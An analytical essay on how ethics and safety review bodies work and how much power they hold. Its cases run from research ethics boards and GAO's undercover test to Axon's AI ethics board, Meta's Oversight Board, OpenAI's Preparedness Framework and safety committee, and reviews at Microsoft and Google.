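The investigators also set up a fake board, with a mailbox as its address, and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a proposal to add a clinic to ongoing trials that involved invasive surgery. HHS registered the fake board and then accepted it as the reviewer for the fake device company. Three HHS employees handled about 600 registrations and applications a month and did not check whether the information in them was true.

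### Why a 99 per cent approval rate proves little

The undercover test is much better evidence that Coast was a rubber stamp than its record of one rejection in 356, because a careful board can have almost the same record.

Suppose researchers at each of two universities have 100 ideas for studies, of which 20 are dangerous. At the first university, the researchers know that the board is careful. They drop 12 of the dangerous ideas, redesign 7 to make them safe, and submit one unchanged, hoping it will get through. The board refuses it. At the second university, the researchers know that the board approves whatever it receives, so they submit all 100. The board refuses one harmless study because its paperwork is incomplete.

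| | Careful board | Rubber stamp |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ideas | 20 | 20 |
| Dropped before submission | 12 | 0 |
| Made safe before submission | 7 | 0 |
| Studies submitted | 88 | 100 |
| Studies refused | 1 | 1 |
| Approval rate | 98.9% | 99% |
| Dangerous studies approved | 0 | 20 |

The two boards have nearly identical approval rates, though one has kept 20 dangerous studies away from participants and the other has stopped none. A low approval rate would be just as hard to interpret, because it could mean that the board is strict, that it is unreasonable, or that its researchers haven't yet learned what it wants.

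A count of refusals also depends on how boards record studies that never reach a final decision. After two boards objected to GAO's proposal, GAO withdrew it from both before they could review it further. The boards were right to object, but their records might show only two withdrawals.

Planted proposals are much more informative than approval rates. Assume that a careful board misses a badly flawed study 10 per cent of the time and a rubber stamp misses it 95 per cent of the time. If someone thinks a board is equally likely to be either, seeing it approve one planted study should make them about 90 per cent sure that it is a rubber stamp (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.10)). Its approval rate would have barely changed their mind. The calculation assumes that a careful board would normally catch the flaw, which seems fair for GAO's device, since two boards out of three caught it.

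Comparing each proposal as submitted with the version the board approved would also help. Researchers could say in a confidential survey which ideas they dropped or changed because they expected the board to object. Someone could send the same proposal to several boards, or follow refused studies to see whether another board approved them. A company could do most of this with its own review committee at little cost.

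*Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarises a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 reviews by 20 ethics panels at 10 large medical institutions. The panels consistently discussed the consent form, and they asked for changes to it in 88 per cent of those cases. But half of the reviews did not compare the study's risks with its benefits. Among reviews of studies with more than minimal risk, 21 per cent did not address ways of reducing it.

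Members may have weighed the risks privately before the meeting, so their silence there doesn't prove they neglected them. Still, the pattern resembles the review at Coast, which corrected the reading level of a consent form for an untested device. Reviewers find it easier to improve a document they have than to ask for a missing one. A count of required changes can therefore make a board look stricter than it is, unless the count separates changes in wording from changes in what happens to participants.

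### What researchers and inspectors have measured

*A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) covers 43 studies of American boards. Many of these studies describe who sits on the boards, how long reviews take and what the boards decide. A recurring finding is that boards vary a great deal, even when they review the same study for different hospitals. One may approve it quickly while another demands a new consent form or treats the study as riskier. At least some boards must be too strict or too lenient, but the comparison can't show which, because there is no agreed right answer. There was very little research on whether boards protect participants, and GAO cites the review as one of four that found no validated measure of this.

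The evidence that boards obstruct research is also weaker than many researchers' complaints suggest. In *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, Silberman and Kahn (2011) looked for all the existing data on the costs of review and found 52 studies. They counted a cost as a burden only if it added nothing to participants' protection. They concluded that review was likely to be burdensome in one situation, when several local boards each reviewed the same multi-site study. Federal regulations have since reduced much of this problem by requiring a single board for most multi-site studies funded by a Common Rule agency. But one careless board can now put participants at every site at risk.

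That board is often a commercial one. GAO found that independent boards made up only 2 per cent of the roughly 2,300 active boards in April 2021. But their share of research on experimental drugs rose from 25 per cent in 2012 to 48 per cent in 2021, although the pandemic may have inflated the 2021 figure by delaying work at universities. Private equity firms had bought and merged many of them.

Independent boards appeal partly because they are fast. Among the boards GAO asked, two independent ones took about three weeks from submission to final approval, and two attached to institutions took about 18 weeks. The sample is tiny, and fast reviews aren't necessarily careless. Independent boards often meet several times a week and pay their members, while university boards rely heavily on unpaid staff with other jobs. But a board whose income comes from reviews has an obvious reason to avoid losing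 customers, and some policymakers had raised this worry with GAO.

Inspections could offset that incentive if they were frequent enough. Between the 2010 and 2021 fiscal years, the FDA completed 1,599 inspections and each year reached roughly 13 per cent of the organisations it oversees. HHS's Office for Human Research Protections completed 88 and each year reached less than 1 per cent of the organisations it oversees.

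The FDA found problems serious enough for official action in 4 per cent of its inspections, and in 7 per cent of those at independent boards, while the HHS office found that the board had broken the rules in 42 per cent of its inspections. The HHS office counted any breach, and it also inspected more thoroughly. A team of eight to ten people would read the files on 30 to 50 studies and sit in on a meeting, while the FDA's inspectors read the files on three at most. The HHS office found breaches even more often (52 per cent) in its 29 routine inspections, so the gap isn't explained by its much larger share of inspections prompted by complaints or other warning signs (67 per cent, against about 8 per cent of the FDA's).

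The most common problems in the FDA's warning letters were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. The Common Rule requires minutes to record the votes for and against, the reasons for refusing a study or requiring changes, and a summary of any disputed issue. Boards keep them for at least three years, and federal officials may inspect and copy them. GAO could show what had gone wrong at Coast partly because the board had written down its reasoning. An AI company's reviewers might keep equally good minutes, but usually no outsider has a right to read them.

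An inspection can establish that a board followed its procedures, but not that participants are safer as a result. GAO found that neither agency had ever assessed whether they are. A board's effect on safety is hard to isolate because the researchers, the sponsor and the institution also protect participants. HHS considered collecting reports of harm to participants in a central database, but dropped the idea after many people objected that studies differ too much for the numbers to be comparable.

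GAO suggested measuring boards' effectiveness with fake proposals, audits of meetings by members of other boards, and surveys of participants and researchers. By December 2025, according to GAO's update on its recommendations, HHS had consulted experts but adopted no new method. Staff cuts had slowed HHS's work on inspections. The FDA had found that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5 per cent of the boards it chose to inspect. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years.

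### Facebook's review after the mood experiment

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 users, showing some fewer cheerful posts from their friends and others fewer gloomy ones. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported in *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks* (2014) that people who saw fewer cheerful posts then wrote fewer positive words and more negative ones. The effect was tiny, but many users were angry that nobody had asked their permission.

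The Common Rule did not apply to Facebook, a private company funding its own research. Two of the three researchers had links to Cornell University, but Cornell decided its board did not need to review the experiment, because Facebook had run it and the Cornell researchers had worked only with the results.

A board with a veto might not have stopped Facebook's experiment. The experiment would not qualify today as an exempt behavioural study, because participants in those studies have to agree in advance. But a board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study would be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, participants must also get more information afterwards. A board could have approved the experiment on those terms and asked Facebook to tell the users later, which would have dealt with part of the complaint.

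In October 2014 Facebook announced an internal review process for research. Two of its employees, Jackman and Kanerva, described it in *Evolving the IRB* (2016). Managers with research experience screen the proposals and send the more sensitive ones to a group drawn from several departments, including law and policy. The reviewers consider the research's possible benefits and harms, whether users would expect it, and how the company will protect their information.

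These are sensible questions, and some of them go beyond what an IRB would ask. But the group's position is much weaker than an IRB's. No regulation prevents Facebook's executives from overruling it or rewriting its procedures. It doesn't need an outside member, and federal inspectors have no right to its minutes. Jackman and Kanerva explain how the process works but don't report how many studies the group refused or changed, so outsiders don't even know its approval rate, as they did for Coast.

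### Stanford's hold on grant money

Bernstein and colleagues built a process at Stanford University to address the harms that the Common Rule excludes from boards' review, and describe it in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021). Grant applicants write a statement explaining the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and how they will reduce them. A panel of academics from different disciplines reads the statement and may ask for changes, sometimes more than once. Applicants can't receive the money until they complete the process.

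In its first year the panel worked with a large grant programme for AI research and handled 41 proposals. It most often raised concerns about harm to minority groups, involvement of the people the research would affect, misuse of the results by others, and how representative the data were. Of the 26 researchers who answered a survey, 15 (58 per cent) felt that the process had influenced the design of their project. With so few answers, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 37 to 77 per cent. All 26 were willing to go through the process again.

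This survey is better evidence than an approval rate because it asked about changes to the research itself. But it covered one programme at one university in a single year, with no comparison group. The researchers were reporting on their own work to colleagues who might review their next grant. Some may have counted a small change as an influence, and others may have forgotten ideas they dropped before writing anything down. Their unanimous willingness to return is also ambiguous, since people will go back to a panel that helps them or to one that asks little of them. The survey could not show whether the projects went on to do less harm.

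The Stanford panel reviews projects at the proposal stage, which is clearly better than three weeks before launch. Researchers can still change their plans easily, and they have a strong reason to answer the panel's questions promptly. A company could do something similar by withholding a project's budget or computing time until its reviewers had finished. However, this power weakens once the money has gone out, whereas an IRB can suspend a study that is already under way. Researchers who find another funder also don't need the Stanford panel's approval.

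## What can a board achieve if it may only advise?

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and most American police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. Its members were academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials from outside the company. They met twice a year, according to MuckRock's *Shifting from Tasers to AI, Axon wants to use terabytes of data*, and one of them, Jeremy Gillula, said the board was advisory and could not directly affect policy.

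The members did have some leverage. They saw products that Axon was only considering, they could publish reports, and the company had promised to consult them. Axon also benefited from their reputations as long as they stayed.

### Six years without face recognition

In 2019 Axon's AI ethics board concluded that face recognition was too unreliable to justify its use on police body cameras. Rick Smith, the company's founder and chief executive, accepted the advice and said Axon would not sell the feature for the time being. The board had other successes. Nine members recalled in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that Axon had withdrawn a tool for collecting data from social media and had backed laws to control licence plate readers.

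Axon had other reasons to accept the advice on face recognition. The software was less accurate on live video than on posed photographs, studies had found racial bias in it, and civil liberties groups were pressing the whole industry to hold back. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the company and its advisers wanted nearly the same thing.

Advice against using software because it is inaccurate also loses force as the software improves, and Axon could decide for itself when it was good enough. In December 2025 it began a trial of facial recognition with the police in Edmonton, Canada. The Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested* reports that the cameras of about 50 officers checked faces against watch lists of some 7,000 people. The officers did not see the matches, which staff analysed later at the station. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition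 on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) called the trial early field research, not a launch, and cited better accuracy and clearer oversight. He presented the 2019 pause as Axon's own decision and did not mention the board that had recommended it.

Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the board, wanted Axon to disclose the evaluations behind its claim of better accuracy. The province's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment on the day they announced the trial, too late to review it beforehand. The police had planned to end the trial at the end of December, but Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026) still described it as under way in April.

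### The drone and the nine resignations

In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, a plan to fit Tasers to drones and robots. Members spent more than a year on it. The company wanted to run a small trial in which police would use the drone only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the trial.

The members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also worked out conditions for a responsible trial. The Policing Project lists some of the safeguards they considered essential: the weapon should never be autonomous, officers should first try to calm the situation, and police forces should get permission from legislators. This was a sensible use of an advisory role, since advisers who only say no have little influence once the company overrules them.

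Later that month a gunman attacked an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones for schools and other public places, supported by surveillance cameras. The board had never considered such a use. Government Fleet reported that Axon promised a working proof of concept in 2023 and a full system in 2024. Friedman told The Markup (*Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023) that he had "begged" Smith not to go public without first consulting the board, which the board's operating principles required. Within days, nine of the 12 members resigned.

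Axon paused the programme. In a statement quoted by Police Magazine, Smith called the school drone "an idea, not a product" and said the delivery date had never been a real launch timeline. Public pressure evidently achieved what the members' private pleas had not, but it is harder to tell how much of that pressure came from the resignations. EFF (2022), a digital rights group whose surveillance litigation director was one of the nine, thanked both the board members and the people who had complained on social media. Axon also gave up little by pausing, because it had no finished drone and nobody was waiting for delivery.

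Axon kept pursuing an armed drone after the resignations. In January 2023, when the former members published their reasons for opposing armed drones, the company was promoting them at its own conference. In July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. That September, a spokesman told The Markup that Axon was still exploring a Taser drone but had none for sale. By April 2025, according to DroneLife (2025), Axon was offering police Sky-Hero's machines and the Skydio X10, a drone that sends officers live video. The resignations may have delayed the armed drone, but they did not stop Axon from selling other drones.

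### Who gets to advise

Smith defended the board's lack of power. If the board could govern the company, he said, Axon would have to appoint more people who shared its view of public safety, which would defeat the board's purpose. His argument deserves some weight, because a company will probably invite harsher critics if it can ignore them.

After the resignations, Axon kept an advisory body but made it less independent. In September 2022 it introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of community leaders and academics, led by an Axon executive vice president. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* calls the council independent and says it reviews only a limited number of early-stage products each year. In 2023, The Markup found that the old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website, which had no reports or operating principles from the new council. Axon later posted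 a year-end report from the council. Smith wrote that the Edmonton trial was going ahead with "insights" from the council, but did not say whether its members had supported it.

Google's attempt to recruit outsiders failed much faster. In 2019 it announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to advise on its AI work, then closed it about a week later. Schuett and colleagues attribute the collapse to opposition to some of its members. Drukarch and Viktorova, in *Embedding Ethical Oversight in AI Governance through Independent Review*, also blame a lack of transparency. The failure suggests that a company can't gain credibility from a board if critics reject its members, but it isn't evidence about the value of advice, because the council never gave any. The following year, Google's internal committees, which didn't need public acceptance, refused credit-scoring deals.

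### Binding on posts, advisory on policy

Meta gave its Oversight Board both binding and advisory powers. The board's 20 or so members rule on whether individual posts should stay on Facebook, Instagram or Threads, and Meta has to comply. They also recommend policy changes, which Meta must answer publicly but may reject.

Kenji Yoshino, a law professor and board member, discussed both powers in *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026). The board once ordered Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, seemed to threaten his opponents with violence. Meta disagreed, and board members feared that Hun Sen would retaliate by banning Facebook, but the company took the video down. Yoshino said Meta had always obeyed such rulings.

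He nevertheless thought the recommendations had done more good than the rulings. Many rulings correct obvious mistakes, such as Meta's failure to remove a post that used a picture of a curtain to urge transgender people to kill themselves. That ruling dealt with one post, but the board also asked whether Meta trained its moderators well enough to recognise coded abuse, and better training could affect many more. Kate Klonick, a legal scholar who studied the board's creation from inside Meta, said some senior staff had tried to stop the project and later came to like it. In her account, the policy team values the board because it does difficult thinking for them. This fits Aghion and Tirole's model, in which advisers have most influence on questions the decision-maker has not worked out.

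By July 2026, Meta's Oversight Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that, by the board's count, Meta has adopted roughly 75 per cent of the recommendations in whole or in part. The board's annual report for 2024 gave a figure of 74 per cent, but for "implementation or progress". The board requires Meta to supply proof of implementation, which makes the figure more credible than a company's unsupported claim.

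"Progress" can include unfinished work, though. An appendix that Meta published for the second half of 2025 lists 73 recommendations on policy and enforcement, of which 13 were complete, 47 were in progress and 12 were long-term work. Meta expected to give no further updates on the remaining one. The list can't be used to check the 75 per cent figure, because it omits most of the 326 recommendations Meta had answered by then, and many of those may be finished. But it does show how much the figure could depend on unfinished work.

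A count also gives small and large changes the same weight, and may include changes Meta was already planning. Figures for what happened after a change are more useful. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) gives an example from Meta's side. Following the board's guidance, Meta wrote more specific notices to users whose posts it had removed after a government reported them. Over a year, the rate at which it notified users rose by 9 per cent on Facebook and 16 per cent on Instagram.

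The limits of the Oversight Board's advisory powers became obvious in January 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme and loosen its rules on attacks against immigrants and LGBT people. Michael McConnell, a co-chair of the board, told Fortune (2025) that the revised standard "came as a surprise to us". Meta could adopt three-quarters of the board's recommendations and still make one of the largest policy changes in the board's history without involving it.

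### When a threat to resign works

Within weeks, a coalition of more than 250 campaigners and organisations urged the members of Meta's Oversight Board to resign together. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* quotes their argument that the board had no real power and was helping to hide Meta's disregard for human rights. The board stayed and promised to examine the changes through its cases.

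A threat to resign can change a decision if the company expects to lose more from the resignations than it would gain by going ahead. Suppose a project is worth $20 million to a company and losing its board would cost $50 million in sales and reputation. If the leaders see a 30 per cent chance that the members will leave, the expected cost is $15 million, and they go ahead. At 60 per cent, it is $30 million, and they hold back. Members therefore have to make the threat believable before the company commits to the project. Axon's board had stayed when the company rejected its earlier advice, so Smith could reasonably have expected it to stay again.

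A board can threaten to resign many times but can do it only once. After the members have gone, the company has already suffered the $50 million loss, so the prospect of that loss no longer deters it from even a project worth $1 million. The members also lose their access. Friedman could examine Axon's plans before the public knew of them while he was on the board, but by 2025 he was asking through the press for the Edmonton evaluations. Members could leave one at a time so that those remaining could still threaten to resign, but a single departure attracts less attention, and the company may choose the replacement.

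Axon clearly lost some goodwill. The Jubitz Family Foundation, a shareholder that promotes nonviolence, put forward a proposal to stop the armed drones and complained that Smith had not committed to heeding the new council either. A financial loss is much harder to find. Axon expected revenue of just over $1.5 billion in 2023, and figures in Critical Communications Review (2026) add up to about $900 million for the second quarter of 2026 alone. It might have grown faster with its board intact, but its main customers are police forces, which may care little that its critics left. A company probably has more to fear if it sells to the general public or relies on scarce researchers who could resign too.

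Meta's members had more to lose by resigning than Axon's, because they would have given up their binding rulings as well as their access. By staying, they kept a public platform. In October 2026, IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026) reported that they had criticised Meta for wrongly removing an Instagram account linked to the "No Kings" protest movement in the United States. But by staying, they may also lend respectability to decisions the board can't influence. Yoshino worried before he joined about becoming a "heat shield" for Meta, but said he had seen no evidence that the board had slowed regulation. As a member, he isn't a neutral judge of this, and nobody can observe how lawmakers would have acted without the board.

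### What Meta's board recommends to AI companies

Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to create bodies that can make some binding decisions. The companies should have to respond publicly to the rest of the bodies' advice. Members should serve fixed terms, be removable only for cause, and control who joins. They should judge the company by standards it can't change for convenience, and publish their reasons. The bodies' funding should be irrevocable.

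The funding condition matters because Meta put pressure on its own board without changing any of its rulings. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported in April 2026 that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly, might end it after 2028, and was referring fewer cases. Reuters reported that the board secured another $13 million in May to operate through 2028. The money goes into an irrevocable trust, so Meta can't take it back, but it can decline to add more. Quartz (2026) reported that the board had sought to work with AI companies and that Meta had not moved the process forward.

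Meta's division of powers is also hard to copy for AI. Obeying a ruling on one post is usually easy for Meta, and it kept the final say over policies that affect billions of posts. An AI company could similarly let a board make binding rulings on individual users' complaints but only advise on releases. That might be worth having, but it would leave the most dangerous decisions with the company. A binding ruling on a release would be much harder to obey, and the board's members would need technical knowledge that judging a post does not require.

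Other social media companies considered boards like Meta's and decided against them. Klonick said they told her their reputations weren't suffering the way Meta's was. They could also read the board's published opinions for free. Yoshino expects AI companies to hold back too until they have their own crisis.

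## Who can overrule the reviewers, and must they record why?

Meta's Oversight Board can at least publish its disagreements with the company. OpenAI's main reviewers are its own employees, and their rules settle nearly every question of authority in the chief executive's favour. Those rules are in Appendix B of the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). They were still in use in May 2026, when OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cited Appendix B for details of how the company decides on releases. OpenAI wrote the new framework to meet new laws in California and the European Union, and its announcement called the older one the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

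The Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI (2025) described as a cross-functional body, makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision. The board of directors may then reverse that decision or order a different course.

### The chief executive's committee

The chief executive or his delegate also appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, and he may reappoint them. OpenAI says this balances continuity with fresh perspectives, which is reasonable, but a member who wants a second year needs the goodwill of the person whose plans she reviews. Schuett and colleagues suggest letting the group pick its own members, which would remove that dependence.

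The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so the group could apparently recommend a launch even if six of seven members thought a model's safeguards were inadequate and the chair disagreed. Appendix B does not require a vote or a record of one, unlike the Common Rule for research ethics boards.

The group has the same three options as the committee in the hypothetical release: recommend the launch, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose something better. None of these is a flat recommendation against launching, although demanding safeguards that nobody knows how to build would have much the same effect. OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be as targeted and "non-disruptive" as possible while still reducing the risk. This is good advice for a reviewer who would otherwise ask for a six-month delay over a fault that a filter could fix,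 but a reviewer who thinks the model is too dangerous to release in any form has to justify the disruption as well as the danger.

Appendix B also denies the group the power to "filibuster", or block a decision by prolonging the debate. A company has good reason to rule this out, since a committee could otherwise veto a decision by never reaching a conclusion, without having to defend the veto. But the clause is broader than it needs to be, because it lets the leadership decide without the group's participation even if the group is ready to give its advice the next morning. A narrower clause could give the group ten working days to respond and let the leadership proceed without its advice only if the group missed the deadline.

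The framework requires OpenAI to have sufficient safeguards before releasing a model that crosses a "High" capability threshold. But Appendix B gives the chief executive the job of accepting any residual risk, and the framework lets him reject the group's recommendations. The rule therefore prevents him from releasing a model only if he himself judges the safeguards insufficient.

The group also relies on other people for its evidence. Under the first version of the framework, a dedicated Preparedness team ran the tests and sent a monthly report to the group, the leadership and the board. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded this team at the end of July. OpenAI denied it. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) reports a spokesperson as saying that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi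 Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts senior staff divide the work by subject, so the dispute is mostly about whether this arrangement still counts as a team. If it doesn't, the Safety Advisory Group may be the first body to consider a model's different dangers together.

### What OpenAI writes down

The first version of the framework, which OpenAI (2023) published that December, already had the filibuster clause and left the final decision to the chief executive, but it provided for more people to see the paperwork.

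| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing the group | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
| Documents for the board | Sent without the board having to ask | Available to the board's committee, which can require reports |
| What staff can see | Reports and decisions, with redactions | A summary on request, with limits for highly sensitive information |
| Guidance to the group on pausing a model | A last resort, but potentially necessary | No mention of pausing |

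Each change is small, and OpenAI may well still send its directors the same documents. But a director who has to request a report must first suspect there is something worth asking about. The same goes for an employee in another department, who may not know that the group has met.

OpenAI commits to documenting the reports that go to the group, along with the group's decision and reasoning, but the framework contains no matching commitment to record why the chief executive rejected a recommendation. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for launching, but it could give those reasons in full without mentioning that its reviewers had advised against the launch. An employee who asked for a summary of the group's recommendation could detect an override by comparing it with what the company did, but someone outside the company couldn't detect one from the system card alone.

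The *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer to requiring a documented override. When OpenAI accepts the residual risk of a model, it must write down why the risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold. This framework covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Recording the conditions is especially useful. If an executive writes that a risk is acceptable because filters stop 97 per cent of attacks, and the figure later falls to 80 per cent, anyone with the document can see that the original reason no longer holds.

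Still, the company has to justify the risk but doesn't have to explain why it disagreed with its reviewers. Their recommendations are supposed to inform the document, but an executive could file a good justification after either following or ignoring their advice. A documented override would also need to include the reviewers' conclusion in their own words and the executive's answer to it.

### The board's Safety and Security Committee

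OpenAI's board created a safety committee in May 2024. ITPro's *OpenAI says it's charting a "path to AGI"* reported that its leaders were directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, and chief executive Sam Altman. The committee was to spend 90 days examining the company's safety processes and then make recommendations to the full board. Altman would therefore have helped advise the board on decisions that he or his staff had made.

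That arrangement lasted less than four months. In September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the Safety and Security Committee would become an independent committee of the board. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. Altman was no longer on it. The company's leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and the committee and the full board could delay a release until their concerns were addressed.

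Later accounts of this power differ. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, reported that the committee could halt a release it found unsafe, but Kolter told him it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story, wrote that the committee has the final say on releases. Kolter may have said "request" only out of politeness. But if the leadership could refuse the request, the committee would be advisory unless the full board backed it. Most likely, the committee can stop a launch, but launches don't need its approval.

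Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the committee has done so. In November 2025, O'Brien asked Kolter whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, and Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential. Some confidentiality is sensible, since the committee hears about unfixed security flaws and its members need to speak frankly. But disclosing how many releases it had delayed over 14 months would reveal no flaws and very little about who said what. Without that number, outsiders are in the same position as with Microsoft's 1,900 sensitive-use cases.

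Kolter spoke a few days after OpenAI agreed on a new corporate structure with two state attorneys general, who made his oversight part of their conditions. He would sit on the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and could attend the for-profit company's board meetings as an observer. He said the agreements largely confirmed the powers his committee already had. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group that had often criticised OpenAI, was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff.

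Staff would matter a good deal, because four people who have other jobs and hear about a model from the managers who want to release it will seldom know enough to object. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the four would have formal authority, but the managers would usually have real authority.

Using formal authority has also backfired on OpenAI's board before. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, but he was back within five days, after nearly all the company's employees had threatened to leave. Of the four directors who removed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Delaying a model is much milder than dismissing a chief executive, and staff might well support a delay. But directors who expect a public fight with Altman will probably be selective about when they use their authority.

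In September 2026 the committee gained Paul Christiano, a member who is much harder to brief selectively. While working at OpenAI, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models. He left in 2021 and later founded a research centre that studied how to tell whether a model might threaten the people who built it. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

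His appointment should make the committee better informed, because he can read a test result and ask what the testers left out. But the published rules don't let a single member delay a release. He also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and by that standard there is little to judge the committee on so far. Later that month, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the explanation to Jain and doesn't mention the committee or the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which explained why an earlier version was safe to release, doesn't mention them either.

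### Reversing a decision and consenting to one

A board that can reverse a decision may be able to do so before it takes effect. If the chief executive approves a model on Monday for release on Friday, the directors have four days to stop it. The important difference from a prior-consent rule is that the release goes ahead if the directors do nothing, whereas a consent rule would block it until they had met, read the papers and agreed.

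Evidence that would justify delaying a model's launch may not be enough to justify withdrawing the model later. Suppose the directors see a 10 per cent chance that a model will cause $100 million of harm, an expected loss of $10 million. Delaying the launch until the engineers have fixed the problem would cost $4 million in sales, so they should delay. If the directors see the same risk a month after launch, when customers have built products on the model, withdrawing it would cost $30 million in refunds and lost business, so they leave it running. Withdrawal may also prevent less harm by then, because some of the harm may already have happened. If the company has let people download the model, it can't withdraw it at all.

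Requiring directors' prior consent also has drawbacks. Directors could probably examine six major releases a year properly. If they had to approve every update, they would soon be as rushed as the committee with fourteen minutes per project, and would approve updates without properly examining them. An urgent fix for a security flaw might also have to wait for a meeting. A consent rule therefore works best when it covers a short list of decisions that are hard to undo, and someone other than the product team chooses them.

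A company that won't accept a consent rule could instead adopt a waiting period. The chief executive would still decide, but the launch could not happen until, say, five working days after the directors had received the reviewers' full report. The launch would still go ahead by default, but the directors would at least have a chance to use their power before launch, when doing so is easier. Research ethics boards have a much stronger power in their one-way veto.

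### A review that Microsoft skipped

A requirement for prior approval also works only if people ask for it. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve their most powerful models before either company released them. In June 2024 Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported an allegation by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval, and that some OpenAI staff believed it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

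Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. It later confirmed that Bing had run small tests that included results from an early version of GPT-4. Microsoft said the safety board had not reviewed these tests beforehand but had approved them afterwards.

Small tests are a sensible way to find problems before a large launch, and there is no evidence that this one seriously hurt anyone. But approval after the test is not equivalent to the prior consent that the rule required. By then, refusing would have meant declaring that one of the board's two parent companies had broken the rules. The correction also suggests that Microsoft's spokesman could not easily find out which model the company had tested or whether anyone had approved it. A simple register of approvals would have recorded both.

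OpenAI's directors seem to have had the same difficulty. In a 2025 Wall Street Journal account of Altman's dismissal, Keach Hagey reported that Altman had told the board that the joint safety board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for the documents and found an approval for only one. According to Hagey, the independent directors learned about the India test when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. The directors had the power to reverse a launch but could not use it until they knew about the test.

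### An evaluation that changed at Google

In March 2023, Google was preparing to release Bard, its answer to ChatGPT. Two reviewers in the company's responsible innovation group had submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking the release, Nico Grant and Karen Weise reported in The New York Times the following month. Two people familiar with the process told the reporters that Jen Gennai, the group's director, then removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks.

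Gennai gave a different account. She told the newspaper that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks and harms to the document. Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of such debates.

Both accounts could be largely true. A director is entitled to correct her staff's mistakes, and companies commonly have a rule that reviewers should describe risks and leave the decision to others. But if the recommendation was removed before the document reached the executives, they could approve Bard without overriding anybody, and a count of overrides would miss what happened. The company could fix this easily by keeping the reviewers' original text and having the director add her corrections under her own name. Executives could then see the disagreement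 and decide who is right.

On paper, Google's later rules give its reviewers more power than OpenAI's reviewers have. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for a safety case when a model reaches one of its capability thresholds for misuse. The model can go on general release only after an appropriate corporate governance body finds that case adequate. A revision in September 2025 extended safety case reviews to some large-scale internal uses.

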